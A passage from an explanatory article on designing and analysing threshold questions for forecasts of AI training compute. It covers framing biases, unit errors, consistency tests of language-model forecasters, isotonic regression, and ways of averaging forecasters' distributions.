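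Partition dependence seems to persist when people trade for money. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013) found it in market prices. The Journalist's Resource describes a laboratory experiment in which 192 people traded bets on financial, sports and weather outcomes. The researchers divided each outcome's possible values into four intervals, then merged the lowest two for one group of traders and the highest two for another. A second experiment, with sports bets over several weeks, also found clear evidence of partition dependence, and data from real markets on horse races and economic statistics were consistent with it. A compute market that sells contracts on ranges of FLOP could have the same problem.

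One remedy is to ask in two steps. The forecaster first gives the chance of passing 10^28, then divides 100% among the higher ranges, assuming the record passes it. The number of higher ranges then can't affect their total probability. But the first answer may still lean towards 50%, and any error in it affects every higher range. The forecaster also has to reason about conditional probabilities, which takes more effort.

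Another remedy is to choose ranges that the forecaster considers equally likely, so that an even spread is the correct answer. This requires preliminary questions, and the ranges will differ between people. Neither remedy deals with the influence of earlier answers. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* treats this influence as a separate bias, and its model estimates both biases from the answers to online or workbook surveys. Designers can also look for the influence of earlier answers by varying the order of questions, but forecasters may find a shuffled ladder tiresome and produce more reversals.

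### Asking for a probability or a date

A forecaster can give the chance that some run passes 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, or name the year by which a run is 50% likely to have passed it. In the surveys about human-level AI, which asked about capabilities rather than compute, asking for a year produced much earlier dates than asking for a probability. In the 2023 survey by the research project AI Impacts, it halved the predicted wait.

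*Forecasting AI Progress*, which found a gap of 57%, analysed forecasts from 289 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. In a model that included the researchers' backgrounds and features of the survey, only the form of the question significantly predicted the forecast date.

Part of this gap may come from the analysis. To find a 50% date, the team fitted a gamma distribution curve to each person's three answers. A researcher who answers with dates states the 50% date directly. If a researcher answers with probabilities and gives only a 20% chance within 50 years (the longest period in the question), the team has to estimate the 50% date from the curve. An exponential curve, the simplest gamma distribution, would put it 155 years away. The fitted curves also assume that human-level AI is certain to arrive eventually, which some researchers may not believe.

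In the running example, expecting compute to reach every threshold just six months earlier would raise the chance of passing 10^29 by the end of 2028 from 15.9% to 38%. At the recent growth rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, that shift is equivalent to expecting 0.35 orders of magnitude more compute on any given date.

The designer can ask half the panel for probabilities and half for dates, and publish both results. This shows how the choice of question affects the answers, but it halves the sample for each question, and readers still won't know which half to believe. If the forecast serves a single decision, the designer can ask only the kind of question that decision requires, though the forecast is then harder to use for anything else. A legislator setting a threshold for 2028 needs probabilities for that year, while a company deciding when to build a power supply needs dates. Questions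 about dates should also allow the answer "never", so some forecasts will have no average date.

### Units and notation

Some AI papers measure training compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a computer that performs 10^15 operations per second for a day:

10^15 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

A forecaster who converts correctly will answer almost the same question whether the rungs are in FLOP or petaFLOPS-days. A rung at 100 million petaFLOPS-days is 8.64 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly below 10^28, so the chance of passing it in the running example is 87.0% instead of 84.1%. But a forecaster who overlooks the "days" and counts only one second of work will underestimate the rung by a factor of 86,400, or nearly five orders of magnitude. The abbreviation "FLOPS" makes this mistake more likely because some writers use it for operations per second and others as the plural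 of FLOP.

Computer notation can cause a tenfold error. A writer who types "10e26" may intend 10^26 (correctly written as 1e26), but the expression means 10^27, so readers have to guess which number was intended. The Metaculus question about exfiltrated AI models used "10e" rungs, which could have caused this error.

Suppose a question asks about a run above "10e28" FLOP. In the running example, a forecaster who reads this as 10^29 answers 15.9%, and one who reads it as 10^28 answers 84.1%. If everyone on a panel holds this same belief but a third of them misread the threshold as 10^28, the average will be 39%, and the confusion over notation will look like a disagreement about AI. A check for reversals can't catch the mistake if a forecaster misreads every rung the same way, because that shifts the whole ladder by one order of magnitude and leaves the answers in order. The person who resolves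 the question might also misread the threshold.

The designer can write each threshold as a power of ten and add a familiar comparison, such as "10^28 FLOP, about 11 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra". But the comparison is an anchor, and it will become wrong if someone revises the estimate for Astra. The designer can also begin by asking for the compute of the largest run so far. A forecaster who answers 9 × 10^27 instead of 9 × 10^26 has probably made a unit error, which the designer can correct before the ladder begins. This adds a question and draws attention to the current record, but a careful forecaster would start from that record anyway.

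The units for probability also affect the answers, especially at the highest rungs. In a 2023 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave "1 in X" odds and were shown examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes. The examples may have anchored people as much as the units did. The designer could allow decimals or odds so that forecasters don't have to choose between 0% and 1% for a rung they consider very unlikely. But people are unfamiliar with small probabilities, so the extra digits may only make a guess look precise.

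### The final run or the whole project

A question about "the compute used to develop the model" could refer to the whole project or only the final training run. If the whole project uses three times as much compute as the final run, a forecaster with the belief in the running example would give a 48% chance that the project passes 10^29 FLOP, compared with 15.9% for the final run. Both answers are valid, but averaging them gives a probability that applies to neither the project nor the final run.

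The question should therefore say what counts, name the source used to resolve it, and give an example of a model with its official figure. It should also cover less obvious cases, such as a developer that trains a new model by continuing an old run. But each clarification makes the question longer, and people may stop reading before they reach the definition that matters.

### The LEAP dispute

A long and complicated question caused such a problem in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts who make regular forecasts. One question took three and a half pages to describe slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The LEAP report presented this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance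 that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

The blogger titotal explained the error that December, after another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, had noticed it. The report had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The report's main text described the first, a footnote described the second, and the experts had received the third. Even a perfectly rational person can give three different answers. In one of titotal's examples, a forecaster thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect the panel to choose "rapid" with a 90% chance if progress is rapid, and with a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

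0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.

The answer to the third question also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the forecaster expects about 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The best answer is the probability-weighted average, 35%, if the score uses squared errors, as LEAP's does, but it would be the median, 20%, if the score used absolute errors.

Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. Since the report itself had mixed up the questions, titotal thought many respondents probably had too, and at least one experienced forecaster on the panel said he had. If so, correcting the report can't fully fix the result, because nobody knows which question each person answered.

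The organisers corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". They defended the question itself on the grounds that the institute can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even though people in 2030 may disagree about how fast AI progressed. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, added that even a panelist who will choose "rapid" whatever happens can usefully predict how the others will vote. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

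Titotal agreed that some questions should be possible to score and that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report. But readers can't tell from a single answer what a person thinks about AI and what they think about the panel. Someone who says 50% may think that rapid progress has a 50% chance and the panel is reliable, or that the panel will choose at random. Titotal suggested asking directly for the chance of each scenario, then adding one or two questions about the panel that the institute can score. This makes the survey longer, and nobody can score the direct question objectively.

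Compute questions can have the same flaw, because a database entry can differ from the true size of a run. Suppose the forecaster in the running example thinks that if the record passes 10^29 FLOP, there is a 70% chance that Epoch AI's database will show this by the resolution date. If the record doesn't pass 10^29, there is a 3% chance that the database will wrongly show that it did. The chance that the question resolves yes is then

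0.159 × 0.7 + 0.841 × 0.03 ≈ 13.6%,

while the chance that someone actually trains such a model is still 15.9%. The gap is small here, but it would grow if developers became more secretive. To keep the two apart, the designer can ask for both the chance that the database will list such a run and the chance that one will exist. This doubles the number of questions, so it may be worth doing only at one or two important rungs.

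## AI systems answering threshold questions

Forecasting teams now put threshold questions to large language models as well as to people. Unlike a person, a model can answer each question in a series with no memory of the previous one. It can also repeat the whole series fifty times without fatigue. An agent (a model that searches for and reads dozens of web pages before answering) costs about a dollar per forecast, according to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, so its claims about them deserve some caution.

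The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people, at least over a few months. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) puts the professionals' lead at 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that in September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots.

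These results don't show how well models forecast a compute record several years away. Researchers often test models on past questions, but FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* explains that this doesn't work over long periods. A fair ten-year test would have to start ten years ago, and every current model has learned from data about those ten years. Consistency tests don't require known outcomes, so researchers can run them on forecasts over any time span.

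### One run or many

A designer can ask a model about each rung in a separate run, or about all of them at once. Separate runs fit the model in which each answer has its own random error better than any human survey does. FutureSearch used to get a different number, purely by chance, when it asked the same question an hour later. But the runs use the same AI model and often find the same web pages, so they will share some errors, which makes reversals less likely.

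In a joint run, the model does its research once and receives the thresholds in ascending order, so reversals should be rare. But one mistake, such as a misread figure for Astra's training compute, can shift the answer at every threshold. Repeating the joint run several times would show how much the curve varies, but not whether all the runs share a mistake.

Using a different model for each part of a question makes the probabilities less coherent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) examines systems built from several models, each of which gives the probability of one outcome. In a question about the party of New York's next governor, the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes add up to about 134%. In a question about World Health Organization emergency declarations, three add up to only 71%. A compute forecast that gave each range of FLOP to a different model could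 have the same problem.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between asking an AI system about each compute threshold in a separate run and asking about all of them in one run. The comparison would be inexpensive and much easier to run than it would be with people, who remember their earlier answers.

### Logical checks on older models

In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr introduced consistency tests for language-model forecasts in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 one-sentence questions about the future. Both models failed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%. The tests included monotone sequences, in which forecasts of a quantity at successive dates must all move in one direction. The record for training compute can't fall, so a model that forecasts a record of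 10^28.5 FLOP for the end of 2028 shouldn't forecast 10^28.3 for the end of 2029.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) extended this to ten logical rules and eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini. It tested most models on 500 sets of related questions per rule, 200 based on questions from forecasting sites and 300 on news articles. The models answered each question separately. The table shows how often o1-mini broke four of the rules.

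| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27% | 18% |
| A and "not A" add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

The first rule in the table is the closest to a ladder. It is also the easiest to satisfy, because it only requires two answers to be in the right order.

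Small violations didn't count. Paleka and colleagues treated each probability as a price in a market whose prices move as people trade, and calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee. For two neighbouring rungs in the wrong order, with probabilities a and b, their method gives

profit = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

A violation counted if its score was at least 0.01. Answers of 40% at 10^28.5 and 50% at 10^29 score 0.0102, so that reversal would barely count. Smaller gaps are enough near the ends of a ladder, where 2% followed by 6% counts but 2% followed by 5% doesn't.

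The failures on reworded questions suggest how noisy the answers were. If the two wordings meant exactly the same and each answer had an independent, normally distributed error, a 56% failure rate would correspond to errors of about 12 points for questions near 50% and about 7 points near 10%. Both are larger than the 5 points in the error model, so o1-mini would probably have produced many reversals on a long ladder answered one rung at a time. But o1-mini dates from 2024, and current models are much better forecasters.

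More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the ranked probability score for a single yes-or-no question. Across models, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. For the rule closest to a ladder, the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.52. Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

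Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit a bettor could make by exploiting violations of a few consistency rules. The forecasts became more consistent on those rules, but their consistency on other rules and their accuracy didn't reliably improve. A model can also pass several of the consistency tests by answering 50% to every question.

### Newer models

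Tests from 2026 give very different failure rates. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3. On "dose-response" questions, 28% to 33% of the answers in English were in the wrong order. Across ten languages, the rate for three of the models ranged from 26% to 47%. But in English, Opus, Sonnet and Gemini never broke the conjunction rule, under which "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone.

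The conjunction rule is logically closer to a compute ladder than a dose-response rule is, because "above 10^29" means the same as "above 10^28 and also above 10^29". A dose-response rule usually depends on knowing cause and effect, such as that a larger dose has a larger effect. The 28–33% rates therefore suggest that models handle changing quantities badly, but they don't estimate how often reversals would occur on a compute ladder.

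*JevBench* (2026) tests thresholds more directly, on models that return fixed types of answer, such as a yes-or-no probability or a distribution over an ordered scale. The models kept their answers to threshold-type questions in order in 79% of tests on average, with a range of 21% to 96% across models. In another test, a model gives a distribution over the levels of a scale, then answers yes-or-no questions about whether the result will be "level k or higher". The yes-or-no answers matched the distribution only 1% of the time. This suggests that a single model could produce different curves for training compute depending on whether it divides 100% among bins or answers a ladder of threshold questions.

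Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns, then calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. This profit was larger when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. A designer who adds background about AI companies to a compute question should therefore use exactly the same background for every threshold.

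Some frontier models do much better on a different test. *Latent Coherence* (2026) checks whether a model's direct answer matches the answer implied by splitting the question into cases. For example, suppose a model gives an 80% chance that AI investment keeps growing, and says that the chance of passing 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2028 is 20% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. Its direct answer should then be

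0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16.2%.

Two frontier models' direct and calculated answers were within about 2 points of each other on average, while other models had inconsistencies that persisted when the researchers reworded the questions. Within every model, answers with large gaps had two to five times the error of consistent ones. A designer could use this check to find thresholds with unreliable answers before anyone knows the outcome, but it doesn't show whether to trust the direct answer or the calculated one.

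FutureSearch tested nine agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. It reports that frontier agents rarely fail plain logical checks, but doesn't give a failure rate. The agents spent several minutes researching each question, which may partly explain why they seem to do better than the models in *OptimismBench*.

A model's answers to threshold questions can be monotone and still make little sense together. For example, an 80% chance of passing 10^28 FLOP and a 79% chance of passing 10^29 leave only a 1% chance that the record lands between the two. To find problems like this, FutureSearch had a model review each agent's answers to related questions and revise the ones that didn't fit together, then measured how far the forecasts moved. Forecasts from the agent built on Opus 5 moved the least, at 0.96 points per question, and were the most accurate, while those from the agent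 built on Claude Sonnet 5 moved the most, at 2.04 points, and were the least accurate. Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

This is weaker evidence for consistency than it looks. The reviewing model is itself a good forecaster, so the size of its revisions may partly measure how far an agent's forecasts are from the reviewing model's own. The questions also came from FutureSearch's own benchmark, BTF-3, which Epoch AI describes as 1,907 resolved questions, 392 numeric and 1,515 yes-or-no. FutureSearch's comparison used 1,430 of the yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't test how well the agents construct a full distribution.

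### FutureSearch's threshold format

FutureSearch sells joint runs as a product. A customer lists between 2 and 50 conditions on one quantity, from the easiest to meet to the hardest, and the system researches them together. It returns a single explanation and one probability for each condition, and the probabilities never increase from one condition to the next. FutureSearch's *Forecast Categorical and Threshold Questions* explains that the conditions are run together because separate runs don't share research, so their probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

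The guide also warns customers against long lists, because detail beyond about ten options is "usually noise". This is a provider's practical advice, with no accompanying published experiment. It fits the arithmetic for human forecasters, whose rounding cancels most of the benefit of closely spaced thresholds. Seven thresholds spaced half an order of magnitude apart, from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP, would be within the suggested limit, but the thirteen needed for quarter-order spacing would exceed it.

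Customers can also set up the format incorrectly. The system can't reorder the conditions, so a customer who lists 10^29 before 10^28 will get probabilities in the wrong order. A customer may also enter the thresholds as categories, which have to add up to 100%. The correct answers for the four whole-order thresholds in the running example are 99.9%, 84.1%, 15.9% and 0.1%, which add up to 200%. If the system scaled them down in proportion, the chance of passing 10^28 would drop from 84.1% to 42%.

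Asking about each rung in a separate yes-or-no run costs more and loses information in the tails. FutureSearch's *Forecast*, the product's technical reference, lists a high-effort run at $2 to $5, so seven rungs would cost $14 to $35. The system also keeps every yes-or-no answer between 3% and 97%. The seven half-order answers in the running example would become 97%, 97%, 84%, 50%, 16%, 3% and 3%. The last answer is the chance of passing 10^30 FLOP, which the forecaster believes is 0.1%.

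Separate runs on this system aren't independent by default, because FutureSearch adjusts each new forecast to agree with earlier forecasts on related questions, including the customer's own. FutureSearch's *World Modeling* advises customers to turn this adjustment off when they compare versions of a question or repeat one, because otherwise the later answers shift towards the earlier ones. A researcher who left it on while counting reversals would get too low a figure.

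### Disordered curves in survival models

The clearest count of how disorder grows with the number of thresholds comes from a different kind of AI, tabular foundation models, which learn general patterns from many tables of data and then make predictions from a new table without retraining. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (Kim, Lai and Zhang, 2026) used two of them, MITRA and TabPFN, to predict the time until an event such as a death, a machine failure or the end of a spell of unemployment. It also tested XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

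The researchers divided time into 5, 10, 15 or 20 intervals. For each boundary between intervals, the model separately predicted the chance that the event would have happened by then. This chance can't fall as time passes, but the method allowed a model to predict a fall. The table gives the share of curves with at least one such error, averaged over 54 datasets.

| Model | 5 intervals | 10 intervals | 15 intervals | 20 intervals |
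|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRA | 1.5% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| TabPFN | 2.8% | 5.4% | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| XGBoost | 4.7% | 20.8% | 27.4% | 38.6% |

The errors were small. In curves that had errors, the largest error per curve averaged between 0.3 and 2 percentage points, depending on the model and the number of intervals. Kim and colleagues made the curves monotonic before using them, and the two standard methods for doing this, clipping and isotonic regression, gave almost identical accuracy.

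For MITRA, the increase comes almost entirely from having more neighbouring pairs of boundaries that could be out of order. Five intervals have four boundaries and so three neighbouring pairs, while twenty intervals have eighteen pairs. If errors in different pairs were independent, MITRA's results would mean that about 0.5% of pairs were out of order with either five or twenty intervals. For XGBoost, the figure would rise from 1.6% to 2.7%. In the error model for separate answers, by contrast, the rate per pair triples when the number of rungs goes from 11 to 21. The tabular models probably differ from the error model because each makes all its predictions from the same data and changes only the time, so its errors at neighbouring boundaries are similar.

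In judgements about compute, longer ladders are also likely to contain more reversals, most of them small, but the study's percentages probably won't carry over. The tabular models learned from a median of 482 past cases per dataset, while a compute forecaster has one history of growing training runs and has to judge whether that growth will continue. A language model may also find different evidence each time it answers, which would make its errors less alike and reversals more common. The study varied the time and kept the event the same, so the closest compute question is when a run will first pass 10^29 FLOP.

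### From a few percentiles to a full curve

Many bots ask the model for quantiles, usually called percentiles in this setting, instead of using ladders. FutureSearch's system, for example, returns the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of a numeric forecast. If a forecasting platform requires the whole cumulative distribution, the bot has to fill in the rest.

Suppose a platform asks for the cumulative probability at 201 points from 10^26 to 10^31 FLOP, spaced 0.025 orders of magnitude apart. The bot converts the model's five quantiles to logarithms, checks that they are in order and draws a curve through them. It then reads the cumulative probability off the curve at each point.

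The bot can join the points with straight lines or with a cubic spline whose slopes are limited so that the curve never falls. The open-source bot nostreambot uses one such spline, PCHIP.

Neither method specifies how the 20% of probability beyond the outer quantiles is distributed. The bot could set the cumulative probability to 0% at the bottom of the platform's range and 100% at the top. The table shows the effect on the running example.

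| Curve | Above 10^29 | Above 10^29.5 | Above 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's belief | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Straight lines | 17.0% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| PCHIP | 15.1% | 6.2% | 2.6% |

Both curves give close estimates at 10^29, which lies between two of the quantiles. But they greatly overstate the chance of passing 10^30, because they spread the top 10% of the probability up to 10^31. If the platform's range ended at 10^30, straight-line interpolation would put 5.8% of the probability above 10^29.5 instead of 8.1%, even though the model's answers would be the same. The bot can reduce this problem by also asking for the 1% and 99% quantiles, or by using the tails of a normal curve fitted to the quantiles.

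Another approach is to ask the model for a mean and a standard deviation and calculate the curve from those. One winner of a Metaculus bot tournament in autumn 2025 reported success after switching from percentiles to this method. For compute, the model should give the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm.

Unit errors can harm a forecast more than the choice of curve. One such bug lost nostreambot 80 points on a single question. A bot for compute questions can guard against these errors by rejecting any curve that gives a substantial chance of a record below the current one.

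## Correcting and averaging the curves

Most people who use a compute forecast want a single ordered curve from a whole panel. To produce one, the analyst has to correct any ladders whose answers are out of order, then combine the forecasters' curves. The correction usually moves an answer by only a few points, but the method of combining the curves can change the estimated chance of a very large training run by a factor of three.

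### Putting the answers in order

Suppose a forecaster estimates how likely the largest run completed by the end of 2028 is to pass each of five thresholds. The estimates are 97% for 10^27.5 FLOP, 82% for 10^28, 55% for 10^28.5, 61% for 10^29 and 12% for 10^29.5. The 55% and 61% estimates are in the wrong order.

An online form can reject the ladder until the forecaster fixes it. This guarantees an ordered curve, but someone in a hurry may change whichever number is easier to reach, and the designer may never learn that the original answers conflicted. It is slower but better for the designer to show the forecaster the two conflicting answers and ask for a new pair, because no other repair adds information about what the forecaster believes.

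After a survey closes, the analyst can discard respondents whose answers are out of order. *Forecasting AI Progress* excluded 12 of the 310 AI researchers who answered its forecasting questions (4%) because their answers didn't increase as they should. Each researcher gave only three answers, which left few chances to put them out of order. Discarding people can change the result, as it did in von Gaudecker and Wogrolly's stock-market survey.

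The remaining methods change the numbers without consulting the forecaster. Clipping works up the ladder and lowers any answer that exceeds the one before it to match it, so 61% becomes 55%. Kim and colleagues used it on their survival curves. Sorting puts the five numbers in descending order, so 55% and 61% swap places. Isotonic regression finds the ordered answers with the smallest total squared change from the originals, which here replaces both numbers with 58%.

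The methods differ more when the mistake is large. If the forecaster typed 5% instead of 55% at 10^28.5, clipping would give 97, 82, 5, 5 and 5%, because it caps each answer at the level of the rung below and so carries an early mistake into every later answer. Sorting would give 97, 82, 61, 12 and 5%, and isotonic regression 97, 82, 33, 33 and 12%.

Statisticians have had a simple procedure for isotonic regression since 1955, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

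1. Start at the lowest rung and move up one rung at a time.
2. If an answer is higher than the one before it, merge the two into a block and give both their average.
3. If the block is now higher than the answer or block before it, merge those too, and give every rung in the larger block the average of its original answers. Repeat until the block is in order.
4. Carry on to the top of the ladder.

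In the example, 97, 82 and 55 are in descending order. The next answer, 61, is higher than 55, so both become their average, 58. No more averaging is needed, because 58 is below 82 and 12 is below 58. The result is 97, 82, 58, 58 and 12%. The third step would matter for a ladder of 97, 60, 55, 71 and 12%. Averaging 55 and 71 gives 63, which is higher than 60, so 60, 55 and 71 all become their average, 62.

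Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2020), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, use an equivalent formula that gives the corrected answer at rung i directly:

uᵢ = min over k ≤ i of (max over j ≥ i of the average of aₖ, …, aⱼ).

For the third rung, the highest averages that start at the first, second and third rungs are 78, 68.5 and 58. The smallest of these is 58, as before.

### Why the score can't get worse

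Whatever the outcome, isotonic regression does not worsen the ranked probability score. We can see this by treating the original answers a, the corrected answers u and the outcome o as points in a space with one dimension per rung. The score of a is then its squared distance from the outcome, |a − o|².

Every possible outcome is an ordered ladder, because a record that passes a higher rung also passes every lower one. For example, if the record passes three of the five rungs, the outcome is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The ordered ladders also form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only ordered ladders.

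Isotonic regression moves a to u, the nearest point in that set. Now take a small step from u towards o, covering a fraction ε of the distance. The step stays inside the set, so it can't end closer to a than u is:

|a − u − ε(o − u)|² ≥ |a − u|².

Multiplying out, dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives (a − u)·(o − u) ≤ 0, where the dot means multiplying the two lists rung by rung and adding the products. It follows that

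|a − o|² = |a − u|² + |u − o|² − 2(a − u)·(o − u) ≥ |a − u|² + |u − o|².

So the correction lowers the score by at least |a − u|², the sum of the squared changes in the answers. In the example, the score falls by at least 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0018.

If the record lands between the third and fourth rungs, the original answers score

0.03² + 0.18² + 0.45² + 0.61² + 0.12² = 0.622,

and the corrected ones score

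0.03² + 0.18² + 0.42² + 0.58² + 0.12² = 0.561.

The table compares the methods for three possible records.

| Method | Answers (%) | Record between 10^28 and 10^28.5 | Between 10^28.5 and 10^29 | Between 10^29 and 10^29.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97, 82, 55, 61, 12 | 0.722 | 0.622 | 0.402 |
| Clipping | 97, 82, 55, 55, 12 | 0.653 | 0.553 | 0.453 |
| Sorting | 97, 82, 61, 55, 12 | 0.722 | 0.502 | 0.402 |
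| Isotonic regression | 97, 82, 58, 58, 12 | 0.721 | 0.561 | 0.401 |

Sorting is guaranteed not to make the score worse. Here it improves the score if the record lands between the two swapped rungs and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Clipping has no such guarantee, and here it makes the score worse if the record passes 10^29.

The better choice between sorting and isotonic regression depends on how likely the record is to land between the reversed rungs. If that chance is p and the size of the reversal is d, sorting lowers the score by 2dp on average and isotonic regression lowers it by dp + d²/2, so sorting is better when p is greater than d/2. In this case d/2 is 3%, while the forecaster in the running example gives a 34% chance to the range from 10^28.5 to 10^29. Sorting is therefore the better choice in the middle of a ladder with widely spaced rungs, while isotonic regression is better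 in the tails or on a very fine ladder, where neighbouring true answers are almost equal.

*Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2008) gives the general version of this result. Sorting a disordered curve, or applying isotonic regression to it, never moves the curve as a whole farther from any ordered target. Sorting works better when the target is steep, and isotonic regression works better when it is flat. The target could be the forecaster's real belief or the outcome, though a single answer that was right to begin with may still get worse.

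Their method also works on a grid with a row for each threshold and a column for each date. The analyst can sort the rows and then the columns, or the columns and then the rows, and the two orders can give different results. Suppose a forecaster gives 10^28 a 70% chance by the end of 2028 and 60% by the end of 2029, and gives 10^29 chances of 20% and 65% for the same dates. Sorting rows first gives 60% and 70% for 10^28, and 20% and 65% for 10^29. Sorting columns first gives 65% and 70% for 10^28, and 20% and 60% for 10^29. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest averaging the two grids, which on average is at least as accurate as picking one at random.

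*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) proves that sorting disordered quantiles, or applying isotonic regression to them, cannot increase the total quantile penalty either. This penalty is closely related to the sum of squared gaps, which becomes the continuous ranked probability score when the rungs are so dense that the sum turns into an integral. That score equals twice the quantile penalty integrated over all probabilities from 0 to 1.

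*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives a more general theorem that covers other scoring rules. For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every outcome, provided the scoring rule rewards honesty. But the better forecast may differ from one scoring rule to another, and the guaranteed gain can be tiny, like the 0.0018 above.

### Misread questions

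Correcting a curve can also hide that a forecaster misunderstood the question. Suppose a forecaster's belief is centred on 10^28 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, but they give the chance of being at or below each threshold instead of above it. Their answers are 15.9, 50, 84.1, 97.7 and 99.9%. Anyone who saw those answers would guess the mistake, and subtracting each from 100% would recover the belief.

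An automatic correction destroys the evidence of the forecaster's mistake. Isotonic regression merges all five answers into a flat 69.5%, which looks like the work of someone who has no idea. Sorting gives 99.9, 97.7, 84.1, 50 and 15.9%, which is worse because it looks like a sensible forecast but has a median of 10^29 instead of 10^28. The corrected answers still score at least as well as the raw ones, as the proof says, but they are much worse than the answers the forecaster meant to give.

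The remedy is to publish the raw answers next to the corrected curve, without names if necessary. The analyst can also report the largest change to each person's answers and go back to anyone whose answers moved by more than, say, 10 points. Raw data also lets other people try different analysis choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers and released the code and source data for this purpose.

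### Two ways to average people

Once every ladder is in order, the obvious way to combine forecasters is to average their probabilities at each threshold. This is the most widely used method, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). The alternative is to average their quantiles, so that the combined median is the average of the individual medians, and the same goes for every other quantile. On a graph of cumulative distributions, the first method averages the curves vertically and the second averages them horizontally.

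Suppose one forecaster's distribution is centred on 10^28 FLOP and another's on 10^29, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The table gives the chance of passing each threshold.

| Threshold (FLOP) | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Averaged probabilities | Averaged quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27.5 | 84.1% | 99.9% | 92.0% | 97.7% |
| 10^28 | 50% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 84.1% |
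| 10^28.5 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10^29 | 2.3% | 50% | 26.1% | 15.9% |
| 10^29.5 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 8.0% | 2.3% |

Averaging the quantiles of two normal distributions gives another normal distribution. Here it is centred on 10^28.5 FLOP with the same standard deviation of 0.5, which exactly matches the running example. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a wider curve, with more than three times the chance of passing 10^29.5 FLOP. A planner preparing for the 95% quantile would plan for 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP with the first curve and 4.4 × 10^29 with the second.

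The difference grows as the forecasters' centres move apart. If the centres were 10^28 and 10^30, each forecaster would give only a 16% chance to the range from 10^28.5 to 10^29.5. Averaging their quantiles would raise that to 68%, while averaging their probabilities would keep it at 16% and produce a curve with two peaks, one for each forecaster.

Averaged quantiles also depend on the scale. If the analyst averaged them in FLOP instead of logarithms, the median would be 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP and the chance of passing 10^29.5 would be 6.4% instead of 2.3%. Averaged probabilities are the same on either scale, which is an advantage because some people record compute in FLOP and others in powers of ten.

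In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler proved that the two combined distributions always have the same mean, and that the one from averaged quantiles has the lower variance. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, splits the gap into two steps:

variance with averaged probabilities = average variance + variance of the means ≥ average variance ≥ variance with averaged quantiles.

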